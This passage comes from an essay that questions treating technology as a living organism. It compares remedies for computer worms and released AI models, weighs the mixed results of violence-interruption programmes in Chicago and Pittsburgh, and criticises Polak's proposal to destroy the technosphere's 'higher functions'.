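Containment suits a computer worm because technicians can disconnect infected machines. It suits a published AI model much less well, because thousands of people may have downloaded the file before anyone finds a fault. When a company runs its model only on its own computers, breeding is a better comparison, because the company decides which version to keep. The remedy depends on these facts about copying and control, and anyone who knows them doesn't need the comparison to an organism.

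Even when a metaphor fits fairly well, the remedy it suggests may fail. Gary Slutkin, a doctor who had worked on epidemics, came to see violence as a contagious disease, since one shooting often leads to another in revenge. From 2000 his programme in Chicago sent out workers, many of them former gang members, to calm disputes before anyone retaliated. A 2008 evaluation of seven areas linked the programme to falls in shootings of 16 to 28 per cent in four of them. Pittsburgh then tried a programme partly modelled on Chicago's. Evaluators there found no fall in murders, and gun assaults rose compared with similar neighbourhoods. Violence was presumably about as contagious in Pittsburgh as in Chicago, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the comparison with disease.

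The remedy proposed by those who see technology as an enemy organism needs the most evidence, because it would do the most damage if it were wrong. Polak writes that determined revolutionaries could "take down the technological organism and kill it". But he also says that people are its cells, and killing an animal kills its cells. He plainly doesn't want to kill people, and hopes to destroy only the organism's "higher functions", after which people would control technology again and live in better harmony with nature.

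An animal's higher functions are in its brain, but the technosphere has no such organ. The phone networks that Polak dislikes also carry calls for ambulances, and the computers that run advertising also schedule deliveries of food and fertiliser. Anyone seriously proposing to close such systems would have to specify which ones, in what order, and what the people who depend on them should use instead.

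Polak's essay offers a better starting point with four questions that he thinks should replace vague arguments about whether technology controls society. One is how far people could remove a particular technology after finding that it would make the future worse. People can answer that question one technology at a time, as they did with leaded petrol.
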